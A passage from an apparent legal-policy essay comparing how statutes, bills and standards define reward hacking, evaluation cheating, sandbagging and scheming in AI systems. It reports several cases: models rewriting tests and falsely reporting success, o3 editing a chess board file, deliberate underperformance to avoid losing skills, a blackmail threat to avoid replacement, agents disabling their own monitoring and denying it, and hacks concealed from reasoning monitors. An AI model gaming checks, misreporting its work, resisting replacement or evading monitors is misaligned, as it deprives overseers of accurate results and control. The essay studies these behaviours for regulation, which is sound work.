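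The OECD's memorandum supports the government's position by maintaining that people can always trace a system's objectives, even implicit ones, back to a human who began its development. But it also supports the developer's position, because it uses "human-defined" only for explicit objectives and lists those implicit in training data separately.

The developer's reading would produce strange results for the coding agent that rewrote its tests. If its trainers had rewarded it for passing tests, they would have defined the objective it pursued, and the clause on unintended goals could apply. If they had rewarded only working programs but the agent had still learned to make visible tests pass, nobody would have defined that objective, and the clause could not apply, even though the altered file would be identical. Other parts of the bill's definition, such as those on breaking instructions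 or rules, might still cover the agent.

On balance, the government has the better case. The bill's definition of a covered developer includes a company that has only taken steps to start a training run, and at that point the model has not learned any goal for a court to examine. One purpose of the testing programme is to find out how likely a model is to go wrong, so exempting a model because it has already gone wrong would make little sense. A developer relying on the narrow reading would also have to argue in public that its own model was pursuing goals no human had given it.

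President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, had combined similar ideas. It used the definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401 and also covered models that could evade human control through deception. Its drafters either thought the two were compatible or didn't notice a conflict. The senators could remove the doubt in S. 2938 by adopting the OECD's wording, which California had already used in its own bill.

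### The definition that the FRONTIER Act borrows

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, follows much of SB 53 closely but does not copy California's definition of "artificial intelligence model". Instead, it gives the term the meaning it has in 15 U.S.C. 9401, which defines eleven terms but not that one. The gap matters because the bill defines a frontier model as a kind of foundation model, and a foundation model as a kind of artificial intelligence model.

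A court would probably treat this as a slip and apply the section's definition of artificial intelligence, which brings back the phrase "human-defined objectives". The problem is milder than in S. 2938, because this bill's definitions have no clause on unintended goals for the phrase to contradict. They do cover a model that evades its developer's control or deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If a model did either in pursuit of a goal it had picked up in training, it would clearly be an AI model under SB 53, but a developer could at least argue that it was not one under the federal law.

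That argument would probably fail for the same reasons as under S. 2938. But if it succeeded, California might be unable to fill the gap, because the FRONTIER Act would override most state law on frontier AI, including SB 53.

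## Reward hacking in standards and in statutes

In reward hacking the reward itself is faulty, unlike in the case of the coin agent, which failed despite a correct reward. Legislators have mostly not used the term, but an international standards document on machinery safety has a clause on it, and US government scientists have written about a closely related problem, cheating on evaluations.

### The cleaning robot

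*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the definition of reward hacking that many later writers start from. Reward hacking occurs when a designer's written objective has a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it can make more of them. If the designer notices that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

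Amodei and colleagues attributed reward hacking to general causes, such as the robot's incomplete view of the office, rather than to an incompetent designer in each case. They expected it to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea mathematical. They compare the true reward, which captures what people want, with a proxy, which is the reward the system is trained on. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect to earn. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

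J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < J<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and J<sub>true</sub>(π) > J<sub>true</sub>(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress but makes things worse. For example, a homeowner might value a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each but reward a robot only for cleaning the attic.

| What the robot cleans | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
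| Attic only | 1 | 1 |

A robot that switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the robot were rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, the kitchen would still go unrewarded, but no switch between sets of rooms would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

Even that proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else has an expected score of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is very general. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so if two rewards rank policies differently, some small shift in behaviour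 will raise one and lower the other. When every random mixture of actions is available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem. It also corrects a more encouraging one, that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, apart from some degenerate cases, if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies.

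"Hackable" would make a poor legal test because almost every reward a developer could write would count as hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. It covers any proxy that could be improved in a way that lowers the true reward, even if training is unlikely to find that improvement. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that a regulator could apply more easily. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise together. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A regulator could use the base policy's true reward as a threshold, but would still need a way to measure true reward.

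### How often current models do it

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. The coding experiments by Gabor and colleagues produced much lower rates on problems with sound tests. No single figure describes how often models cheat, because the rate depends heavily on whether they can solve the problem honestly.

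o3 had finished training before it played those games, so it had an instruction to win but received no reward. Researchers often still call such behaviour reward hacking, on the theory that the model learned in training to pursue high scores. This usage is broader than the 2016 definition, which concerned the objective that a designer writes for the system.

*Why do models task game*, a study of recent models, tested whether models game tasks because they misunderstand them. It found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's gaming depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether partial success could earn points. If the model had merely misread the task, its beliefs about the grader's capability should not have affected its gaming.

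Reward hacking can also spread from trivial cases to serious ones. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on examples that did only minor harm, and the rate of successful reward hacking on tasks involving serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacking that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the models may have learned the format as much as the behaviour, and the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use.

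Developers can make reward hacking harder to see by trying to stop it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's longer safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

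If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while the ones the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. An official who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

Companies already look for reward hacking before they release models. In 2025, Anthropic listed reward hacking among the risks it evaluated for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means nearly the same thing as reward hacking but doesn't require a reward.

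### "Reward hacking algorithms" in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report for engineers who put AI into safety-related equipment or use non-AI safeguards to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. The Bureau of Indian Standards published it unchanged, under the same title, as an Indian Standard in 2024.

Clause 8.4.3.1, "Reward hacking algorithms", defines these as "methods where AI technology finds a way to 'game' its reward function" and so reaches a more "optimal" solution. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for a failure that occurs when the reward is badly chosen, but the clause describes it as a technique. An engineer who took the wording literally might search a product for a reward hacking algorithm, find only an ordinary training algorithm and conclude that the product was safe. That conclusion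 could be wrong, because the same training algorithm produces good behaviour or reward hacking depending on the reward.

This changes the subject, though probably by accident. A note in clause 9.1 instead uses the term in its ordinary sense, referring to "the 'reward hacking' problem". The note sensibly points out that a model can finish training successfully by its own measure and still be a poor product. It then attributes the problem to a model "subjectively designed to maximize the given reward function". "Subjectively" is obscure here, and without it the phrase describes almost any model trained by reinforcement learning.

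The drafters also wrote that the solution is dangerous "if it violates assumptions and constraints" of the real-world setting. Reward hacking can apparently be harmless, then, whereas Amodei and colleagues define it as defeating the designer's intent. Suppose a warehouse robot that earns reward for fast deliveries finds a safe route nobody had thought of. The route is a better solution both mathematically and in practice. The word "game" suggests that the drafters didn't mean to include this robot, but the rest of their definition fits it.

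Their example is better than their definition. An AI system sweeps an area with a camera and earns reward for detecting people. It learns to follow people with the camera to keep earning reward, and may miss a critical event elsewhere. Like the robot that closes its eyes, this system controls what its sensor detects. The camera is arguably the more useful case for a safety engineer, because the system appears to be working. It does detect people, and the harm occurs in the places it has stopped watching.

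The drafters then propose two remedies, adversarial reward functions and a pre-trained reward. Both are among the ten that Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016, the first under the same name. The next clause in TR 5469 covers safe exploration, another of the 2016 paper's five problems. Both documents also put a form of "game" in quotation marks. The drafters very likely took this material from that paper, directly or through someone else's summary.

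TR 5469 omits the caveats that Amodei and colleagues attached to their ideas for preventing reward hacking. In an adversarial reward function, the part of the system that gives rewards looks for cases where the other part claims reward it hasn't earned. Amodei and colleagues warned that the checker would have to be more powerful than the system it checks. TR 5469 calls for an independent system that verifies the claims and adapts, but doesn't include this condition. Pre-training means fixing the reward in advance so that the system can't influence it. Amodei and colleagues noted that developers can't then improve the reward, which may create other weaknesses. TR 5469 omits this too. Amodei and colleagues called their ideas preliminary and thought a full solution "very difficult", while TR 5469 says without qualification that reward hacking "is countered by" the adversarial method.

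Pre-training the reward wouldn't solve the problem in the drafters' own example. The camera system maximised a reward for detections without tampering with it, and would do the same if engineers had finalised that reward years earlier. The drafters say that the pre-trained reward should depend "solely on the desired outcome", but an engineer who could write down such a reward would not have had the problem.

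Safe exploration kept more of its original meaning when it was borrowed. In the 2016 paper, the term covers harm that a system does while trying things out, such as pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket, even if its objective is correct. TR 5469 keeps this hazard and gives the example of software that experiments at random while connected to a dangerous industrial process. It adds that enforcing safety rules during training also limits what a system can learn about unsafe situations. But it groups safe exploration and reward hacking under "learning from environment", which loses the paper's distinction between a wrong objective and a dangerous way of learning a correct one.

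### Whether the remedies suit language models

Developers of language models already often pre-train the reward, by training a separate reward model on people's preferences before they train the language model against it, but language models still hack the reward. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments, most of them on games and simulations, in which the proxy and true rewards rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. They conclude that learned rewards are perhaps best treated as aids to training "rather than specifications that should be optimized", which is nearly the opposite of the advice in TR 5469.

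The independent checker is more promising, provided that it checks the right thing. An agent gains nothing by editing a program's visible tests if the checker runs hidden ones. But if the checker penalises suspicious reasoning, Google's experience suggests that the model may learn to leave that reasoning out of its output. A weak checker could also teach a model when it can cheat undetected, since DeepSeek v4 Pro's behaviour depended on how capable the grader appeared.

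The best remedy for the coding agent that rewrote its tests is to make the test file read-only, which the clause doesn't mention. Amodei and colleagues listed this kind of precaution under careful engineering and suggested isolating an agent from its reward signal. TR 5469 discusses supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, but in a later chapter and without linking them to reward hacking.

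TR 5469 was written for industrial equipment, so it would be a little unfair to criticise it for handling chatbots badly. But Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that it has trouble even with some older technology. TR 5469 describes an AI component as a store of knowledge that ordinary software queries, for instance to get a prediction. That description does not fit the adaptive flight controls that NASA tested on a modified F-15, because they issued commands to the aircraft. Nor does it fit a coding agent, which issues commands to a computer.

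TR 5469 imposes no requirements, so no manufacturer can breach clause 8.4.3.1. But Ladkin points out that courts and other outsiders consult such documents to learn what the profession considers proper practice, and that they care less than engineers do about whether a passage is binding. A manufacturer sued over a faulty camera system could argue that it had followed the clause and pre-trained its reward.

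The wording would matter more in the successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, because its documents are technical specifications, which can contain requirements, unlike technical reports. One part of the series is devoted to requirements. An assessor couldn't check a requirement to exclude "reward hacking algorithms", because no such algorithms exist, but could check a requirement to show that a high score reflects good performance.

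### NIST on evaluation cheating

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a narrower approach through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a December 2025 article, NIST treated reward hacking as a training problem, separate from loopholes in evaluations. It uses its own term for the latter, "evaluation cheating", which it defines as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement".

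Under this definition, a model has cheated if its score no longer measures the skill. The harm is to the measurement rather than to the designer's intent, and an evaluator does not have to decide what the model was trying to do.

NIST divides the cases into two kinds. In solution contamination, a model finds the answer, for example in an online walkthrough of a hacking exercise. In grader gaming, it exploits the scoring system. Models in CAISI's tests crashed servers with crude denial-of-service attacks instead of exploiting the intended weakness, and on coding tasks they disabled checks or wrote code tailored to the tests. Looking up an answer is not obviously reward hacking in Amodei and colleagues' sense, because the task may never have forbidden it, but it spoils the measurement as much as grader gaming does.

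CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it had language models review them, as NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains. It gave the models a list of known cheats for each benchmark, examples of what to count and what to ignore, and a flag for unintended solutions. NIST also recommends that evaluators share transcripts so that outsiders can look for cheating. All of this is advice, and the benchmark testing practices that NIST has proposed in a separate draft are also voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened that draft for comment until 31 March 2026.

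NIST's definition of grader gaming would cover the coding agent's edit if the tests belonged to a benchmark, but not in ordinary use, where the developer was trying to repair a program rather than measure a model. This is narrower than the usual meaning of reward hacking, but reasonable for an agency whose business is measurement.

A model that cheats on a hacking test by copying a walkthrough looks better at hacking than it is, so a developer who relies on the score will overestimate the danger and may take unnecessary precautions. Cheating on a test of good behaviour would instead make the model look safer than it is. In both cases, a regulator who receives only the scores can't tell whether the model cheated.

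### What the statutes contain instead

Neither "reward hacking" nor "specification gaming" appears in the EU's AI Act, the Code of Practice, SB 53 or S. 2938. New York's RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act bill largely follow SB 53's incident categories, which include no equivalent term. The nearest clauses treat the coding agent quite differently.

| Text | Nearest clause | Does it catch the coding agent? |
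|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks | Not for one edit |
| Code of Practice | "Misalignment with human intent" or "lack of performance reliability" | Yes, as a tendency to consider |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | No |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Loss-of-control scenario | Probably, if the system is large enough |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incident | Probably not |

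The edit isn't an incident under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and nothing suggests a catastrophic risk. The law has a category for models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but this agent gave its false report to a user. Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act doesn't require injury for loss of control, so a very cautious company might wonder whether to report the agent, though "loss of control" would be a strained description of what happened.

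S. 2938 comes closest to covering reward hacking, because an agent that rewrites a test file arguably fits its clause on unintended goals. The clause includes the right behaviour but would label it a "loss-of-control scenario", an alarming term that also applies to a system that resists shutdown. Someone who read only the number of these scenarios in a government report could badly misunderstand what had happened.

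Leaving "reward hacking" out of a list of reportable incidents does little harm, since a duty to report every gamed test would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. The omission is more serious where a law relies on tests, because a developer may honestly report a meaningless result if the model has gamed a safety evaluation.

Two existing rules partly cover that situation without using the term "reward hacking". The Code of Practice requires evaluations to have internal validity, meaning roughly that they measure what they claim to in the setting where they were run. Undetected cheating would undermine that validity, so a signatory arguably has to look for it. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer who knew that a model had cheated and published the score without comment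 could be violating this rule, while one who never checked might be protected by the exception. The Code's rule is therefore stronger on this point.

### Compliance as reward hacking

*Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (Tlaie, 2024) applies the concept of reward hacking to law, analysing the AI Act as if it were an advanced AI system. In this analysis, the Act's purpose is the true reward and its compliance measures are the proxy.

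Tlaie imagines a company that builds software to screen job applicants. To meet the Act's requirements, the developers train it to match CVs to job descriptions accurately and without discrimination. The software learns to favour applicants who use the right buzzwords and layout, because their CVs are easier to match. The company scores well on its compliance measures but hires worse candidates. Tlaie recommends broader measures, such as skills tests, and regular updates based on how new employees perform.

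The comparison has some support in the technical literature. Skalse and colleagues open with an example about institutions, in which universities reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. Their theorem also gives regulators a reason to expect trouble, since a company can behave in a great many ways and a compliance score is unlikely to rank them all correctly.

But the scenario is invented, and the AI Act fits it poorly because the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy for high-risk systems and does not score them. Tlaie also cites the passage on recruitment as Article 57, but it is Recital 57, which explains why recruitment systems are high-risk and imposes no duty. It isn't always clear who is doing the hacking. The developers choose the measures and the software exploits them, so "hacking" covers two different failures. The developers' part is ordinary corporate behaviour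 that economists already discuss as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

China's standard for generative AI fits the comparison with reward hacking much better, because a company could pass its test with a model that failed every question on other people's rights. The comparison is still imperfect, because a training algorithm applies its reward function exactly as written. An official who notices that a company has passed the test without serving its purpose can refuse the registration, and a European court can interpret a vague duty in light of what the duty is for.

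## Deception and scheming

A model that games a test may also give people a false impression of what it has done, as the coding agent did when it reported success. Legislators have shown far more interest in this than in reward hacking. The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and two bills in Congress all cover some form of deception by AI models, and S. 2938 uses the word "scheming". They differ on who the model has to deceive for the provisions to apply, and on whether anyone has to show what the model was trying to achieve.

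### False outputs, deception, sandbagging and scheming

People often call a chatbot deceptive when it is only wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on questions that many people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they pick up the same misconceptions. Such false answers mislead readers, but nothing about them suggests that the falsehood served a purpose.

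Deception is narrower. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. One of its examples is Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Cicero agreed with one player to attack another, then promised the second player that it would defend them. The definition requires only that a system regularly induces false beliefs because it is optimising for something other than the truth, in this case winning. Cicero doesn't need to have beliefs or aims in the human sense.

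Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) define sandbagging in *AI Sandbagging* as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". They instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and both models did so while still doing well on harmless questions. In that case the person writing the instructions misled the evaluator, so a sandbagged test doesn't always involve a scheming model. A company could have a motive to arrange such a test if a low score spared it an expensive safety measure.

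Models can also sandbag without being told to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a multiplication test and documentation saying that developers would remove the arithmetic skills of any model that scored above 50%. The model got 34% of the answers right, compared with 99% when the documentation gave it a reason to do well.

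Scheming involves a hidden aim. In its best-known form, which Hubinger and colleagues called deceptive alignment, a model has learned an objective its developers did not want and behaves well during training so that training will not change that objective. Once it no longer risks being modified, it pursues the objective openly. Scheming is the broader term, because a model could also start hiding an aim after its release. A scheming model may never say anything false, since it can hide its aim by doing exactly what its developers hoped for.

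### An experiment on covert actions

A hidden aim is hard to observe, so researchers usually measure a proxy. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately failing a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written principles against such actions before it responded, then tested it in 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 environments, that were quite unlike its training examples. The model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% before the training to 0.4% after it.

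However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the model took covert actions less often if it recognised a test and more often if it did not. Part of the improvement may therefore be due to better recognition of tests. o3 is now an old model and its rates are dated, but a regulator who relies on test results will also have difficulty telling better behaviour from better recognition of tests.

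While California's legislators were considering SB 53, they could read about experiments like these in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It described how GPT-4, trying to get past a puzzle meant to block bots, told a person it wanted to hire that it was a human with impaired vision. It also described a model that inserted its own code where its replacement was supposed to go, and a Claude 4 model that indicated it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The committee called the extent of the risk "the subject of considerable disagreement among experts", partly because there was still little evidence. All of these examples came from research settings, and SB 53 excludes most behaviour in such settings.

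### How the legal definitions differ

| Text | Who must be deceived | Is intent or a goal necessary? | Is harm necessary? | Does behaviour in tests count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, "deception" | Anyone | No | No | Yes |
| SB 53 and FRONTIER Act (bill), "deceptive techniques" | The model's developer | Probably, since the model must use them "to subvert" controls or monitoring | No, but catastrophic risk must have materially increased | Not if the test was designed to elicit it |
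| S. 2938 (bill), "scheming behavior" | Human designers or operators | Yes, an intent "to deceive" | No | Yes |
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Not specified | No, ability was enough | No, but there had to be a serious risk | Yes, as evidence of ability |
| AI Act, Article 5, "deceptive techniques" | A person or group of people | Not to distort behaviour; the effect is enough | Yes, or a reasonable likelihood of it | No, it covers supply and use |

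The European Commission's Code has the broadest definition of deception, which begins with "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". Park and colleagues gave a similar definition, but theirs required that the false beliefs be produced in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. The Code's definition omits this cause, so it also covers a model that regularly invents court cases, because readers regularly come to believe in cases that never happened. The drafters may not have intended this, since they list a tendency to "hallucinate" as a separate propensity. The wider definition probably has little practical effect, because a signatory should consider hallucination as a possible source of systemic risk anyway.

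The definition also includes behaviours that serve goals involving the evasion of oversight, such as a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming. It therefore clearly covers sandbagging by a model, but it fits sandbagging by a company less well, because a model that follows an instruction to fail doesn't have to detect the evaluation. The Code's separate requirement of internal validity covers sandbagging by a company better.

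Deception does not trigger an incident report under the Code. The reporting deadlines depend on what happened as a result, such as a death (10 days) or a serious cybersecurity breach (five days). If a signatory has to report an incident, it must analyse the root cause, including any circumvention of its safeguards, and that analysis could cover deception.

SB 53 makes deception reportable, but only in rare circumstances. In the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), critical safety incidents include cases where a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer then has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. This provision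 does not cover a model that deceives only its users, a regulator or an outside evaluator.

The exception for tests is reasonable, because the state would want developers to check whether their models deceive them, and having to report every case they found might discourage them from looking. The exception is also fairly narrow. A developer would still have to report a model that lied to it to get around monitoring during an ordinary test of chemistry knowledge, if the risk was high enough. But researchers designed most of the experiments in the committee's analysis to see whether models would misbehave, so the law would hardly ever require a developer to report the kind of evidence that legislators were given.

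The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, copies this clause almost word for word. It keeps the condition about catastrophic risk but drops the injury requirement for other incidents.

The U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, comes closest to the research vocabulary. It defines scheming as behaviour by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators", including by hiding its "true capabilities and objectives" or attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. Researchers would add that the system hides these things to pursue its aims. The bill omits that condition, so it also covers a model that conceals a single mistake from its operator, even if the model has no plans beyond the current task. A court would probably also apply the definition to a model that hides its capabilities but has no secret objective, despite the "and" in "capabilities and objectives", because the phrase is only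 an example of deceiving people and a testing programme that ignored sandbagging would be of little use.

S. 2938 classes scheming, or an attempt at it, as an "adverse AI incident", and government testers would estimate how likely such incidents are for each system. The bill does not penalise scheming or require developers to report it. Its definition is therefore mainly for behaviour in tests, whereas SB 53 can exclude behaviour because it occurred in a test.

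President Biden's 2023 executive order used deception to help define which models it covered. It applied to models that could perform very well, perhaps after easy modification, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One such task was permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model that could deceive its overseers but never did would have qualified. SB 53's deception provision, by contrast, applies only when a model has actually deceived them.

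Article 5 of the EU's AI Act uses the phrase "deceptive techniques" differently. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that uses invented news to frighten an elderly man into a ruinous investment could fall under the ban. A model that conceals its abilities from its developer would not, unless the concealment also distorted someone's decisions in this way. California's law and the EU's ban share a phrase but cover almost none of the same cases, so a company policy written for one may not satisfy the other.

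### The coding agent and OpenAI's monitoring incident

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the systems meant to detect misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that one agent switched off alerts to the security team because it treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to suppress them. The other removed a monitor while moving a program, then told the user it had not. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

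Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that the agents were doing internal coding work rather than taking a test, and that OpenAI did not class the incidents among its most severe. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring.

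| Text | Coding agent that rewrote its tests | Agent that switched off alerts | Agent that removed a monitor and denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Only if it misleads people regularly | Possibly, as undermining oversight | Possibly, as undermining oversight |
| SB 53 and FRONTIER Act | No, it misled a user | Probably not | Probably not, unless it shows a much greater risk |
| S. 2938 | Depends on its purpose | Depends on its purpose | Probably |
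| 2023 executive order | Weak evidence of ability | Some evidence of ability | Stronger evidence of ability |
| AI Act, Article 5 | No | No | No |

The coding agent edited the tests and reported success. The tests did pass, but its user wrongly believed that the program worked. This is the opposite of sandbagging, since the agent made its work look better than it was. The user might count as an operator under S. 2938, which doesn't define the word. The question would then be whether the agent gave its report in order to deceive him. He had never told it to leave the tests alone, so it might have considered the edit a legitimate part of the job. If its written reasoning included a plan to hide the edit from him, it was scheming under the bill, though the altered file and the report would be the same either way.

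SB 53 is harder to apply to the agent that denied removing a monitor. The agent was working inside OpenAI and lied to a human programmer, presumably an employee, so it probably deceived its developer. But it had already removed the monitor by then, so on a strict reading the lie could be said not to have subverted anything. On a broader reading, the lie could count because it could have stopped anyone from putting the monitor back.

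The bigger obstacle is SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk. One unmonitored coding job falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it might still demonstrate a greater risk if it was evidence that the model would evade monitoring in more dangerous work. The cause, which OpenAI could not identify, therefore matters legally. Reading an instruction too broadly would be a fairly specific fault, whereas a general tendency to evade monitoring would make the model riskier wherever OpenAI used it.

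California has already applied the reporting duty narrowly to a more serious case, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August 2026 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. If an attack on another company by hundreds of agents was not reportable, the October incident almost certainly was not either.

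Another part of SB 53 fits the October incident better, although it doesn't mention deception. AGORA's text shows that large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must also regularly send the state summaries of any such assessments. Both OpenAI agents got around an oversight mechanism, whatever they were trying to do, so a company that takes this duty seriously should consider such cases in its assessment. The FRONTIER Act has no matching item in its list of what a framework must describe.

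### The dispute over "true objectives"

Some researchers object to describing AI systems in mental terms, as S. 2938 does. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers read too many human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for, and that scheming researchers risk repeating these mistakes. A memorable transcript in which a model seems to plot against its developers may reveal little about how the model usually behaves.

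A legal definition of scheming that refers to "true objectives" also implies that a model has settled objectives behind its behaviour, which is doubtful even for the small agent that ran past the coin. A developer's lawyer could argue that the government has to prove these objectives exist, when nobody knows how to find them. The ordinary meaning of "scheming" may also lead officials to imagine far more than the evidence supports, a danger that the work on strategic polysemy describes for other AI terms.

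Courts infer a person's intent from what he did, what he knew and what he stood to gain. Something similar is possible for AI. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni and colleagues define deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share. They define intention by how a system would behave in different circumstances. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome been certain anyway.

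OpenAI could test this on the false denial by rerunning the job many times, sometimes telling the agent that the programmer already knows about the missing monitor. If the denials stop when they can no longer fool anyone, that is evidence that they served to mislead. If they continue, the agent may have lost track of what it did. Neither result depends on whether the agent is conscious or has a mind like a person's. One experiment would not settle the matter, because telling the agent that the programmer knows also reminds it of what happened, and that alone could correct an honest mistake.

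Supporters of mental language object that purely behavioural definitions also cover ordinary errors. The Code's definition, for example, covers the invented court cases. Errors also need a different remedy from deception. A model that gets facts wrong needs better training or a way to look them up, and more tests will help its developers find the errors. More tests might only teach a model that hides things to recognise tests. A behavioural definition can also miss the worst case. A model that behaves perfectly until it is free to pursue another aim produces no false beliefs about any particular action, so an evaluator who counts misleading acts will find none.

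Both objections are fair, but much of the same evidence is useful for either definition, so the choice between them is less stark than it looks.

### What a regulator would have to prove

Under S. 2938, a tester would need evidence of purpose. The most direct source is the model's written reasoning, which developers would have to preserve. A passage in which the model plans to conceal something is fairly strong evidence of purpose, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence against it, since Google's accidental training run showed that a model can stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them. The tester would also want logs of the model's actions and repeated runs in which only the oversight changes. To check for hidden capabilities, the tester could change the consequences of a high score, as Meinke and colleagues did with the multiplication test. A warning in the documentation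 lowered the model's score from 99% to 34%, which is hard to explain as a lack of ability.

Under the Code, an evaluator needs to know how often a model leaves people with false beliefs, but does not have to establish why. Measuring this frequency requires a large sample of tasks and some check on what people came to believe. To separate deception from error, the evaluator could look at the conditions in which the falsehoods occur. Suppose an agent wrongly reports success on 3% of its jobs when a monitor is running and on 20% of similar jobs when it isn't. Poor ability alone would not produce that gap. The gap is good evidence of something worse than error, and the evaluator can find it without using the words "true objectives". Ward, Toni and colleagues would use much the same method to look for intent.

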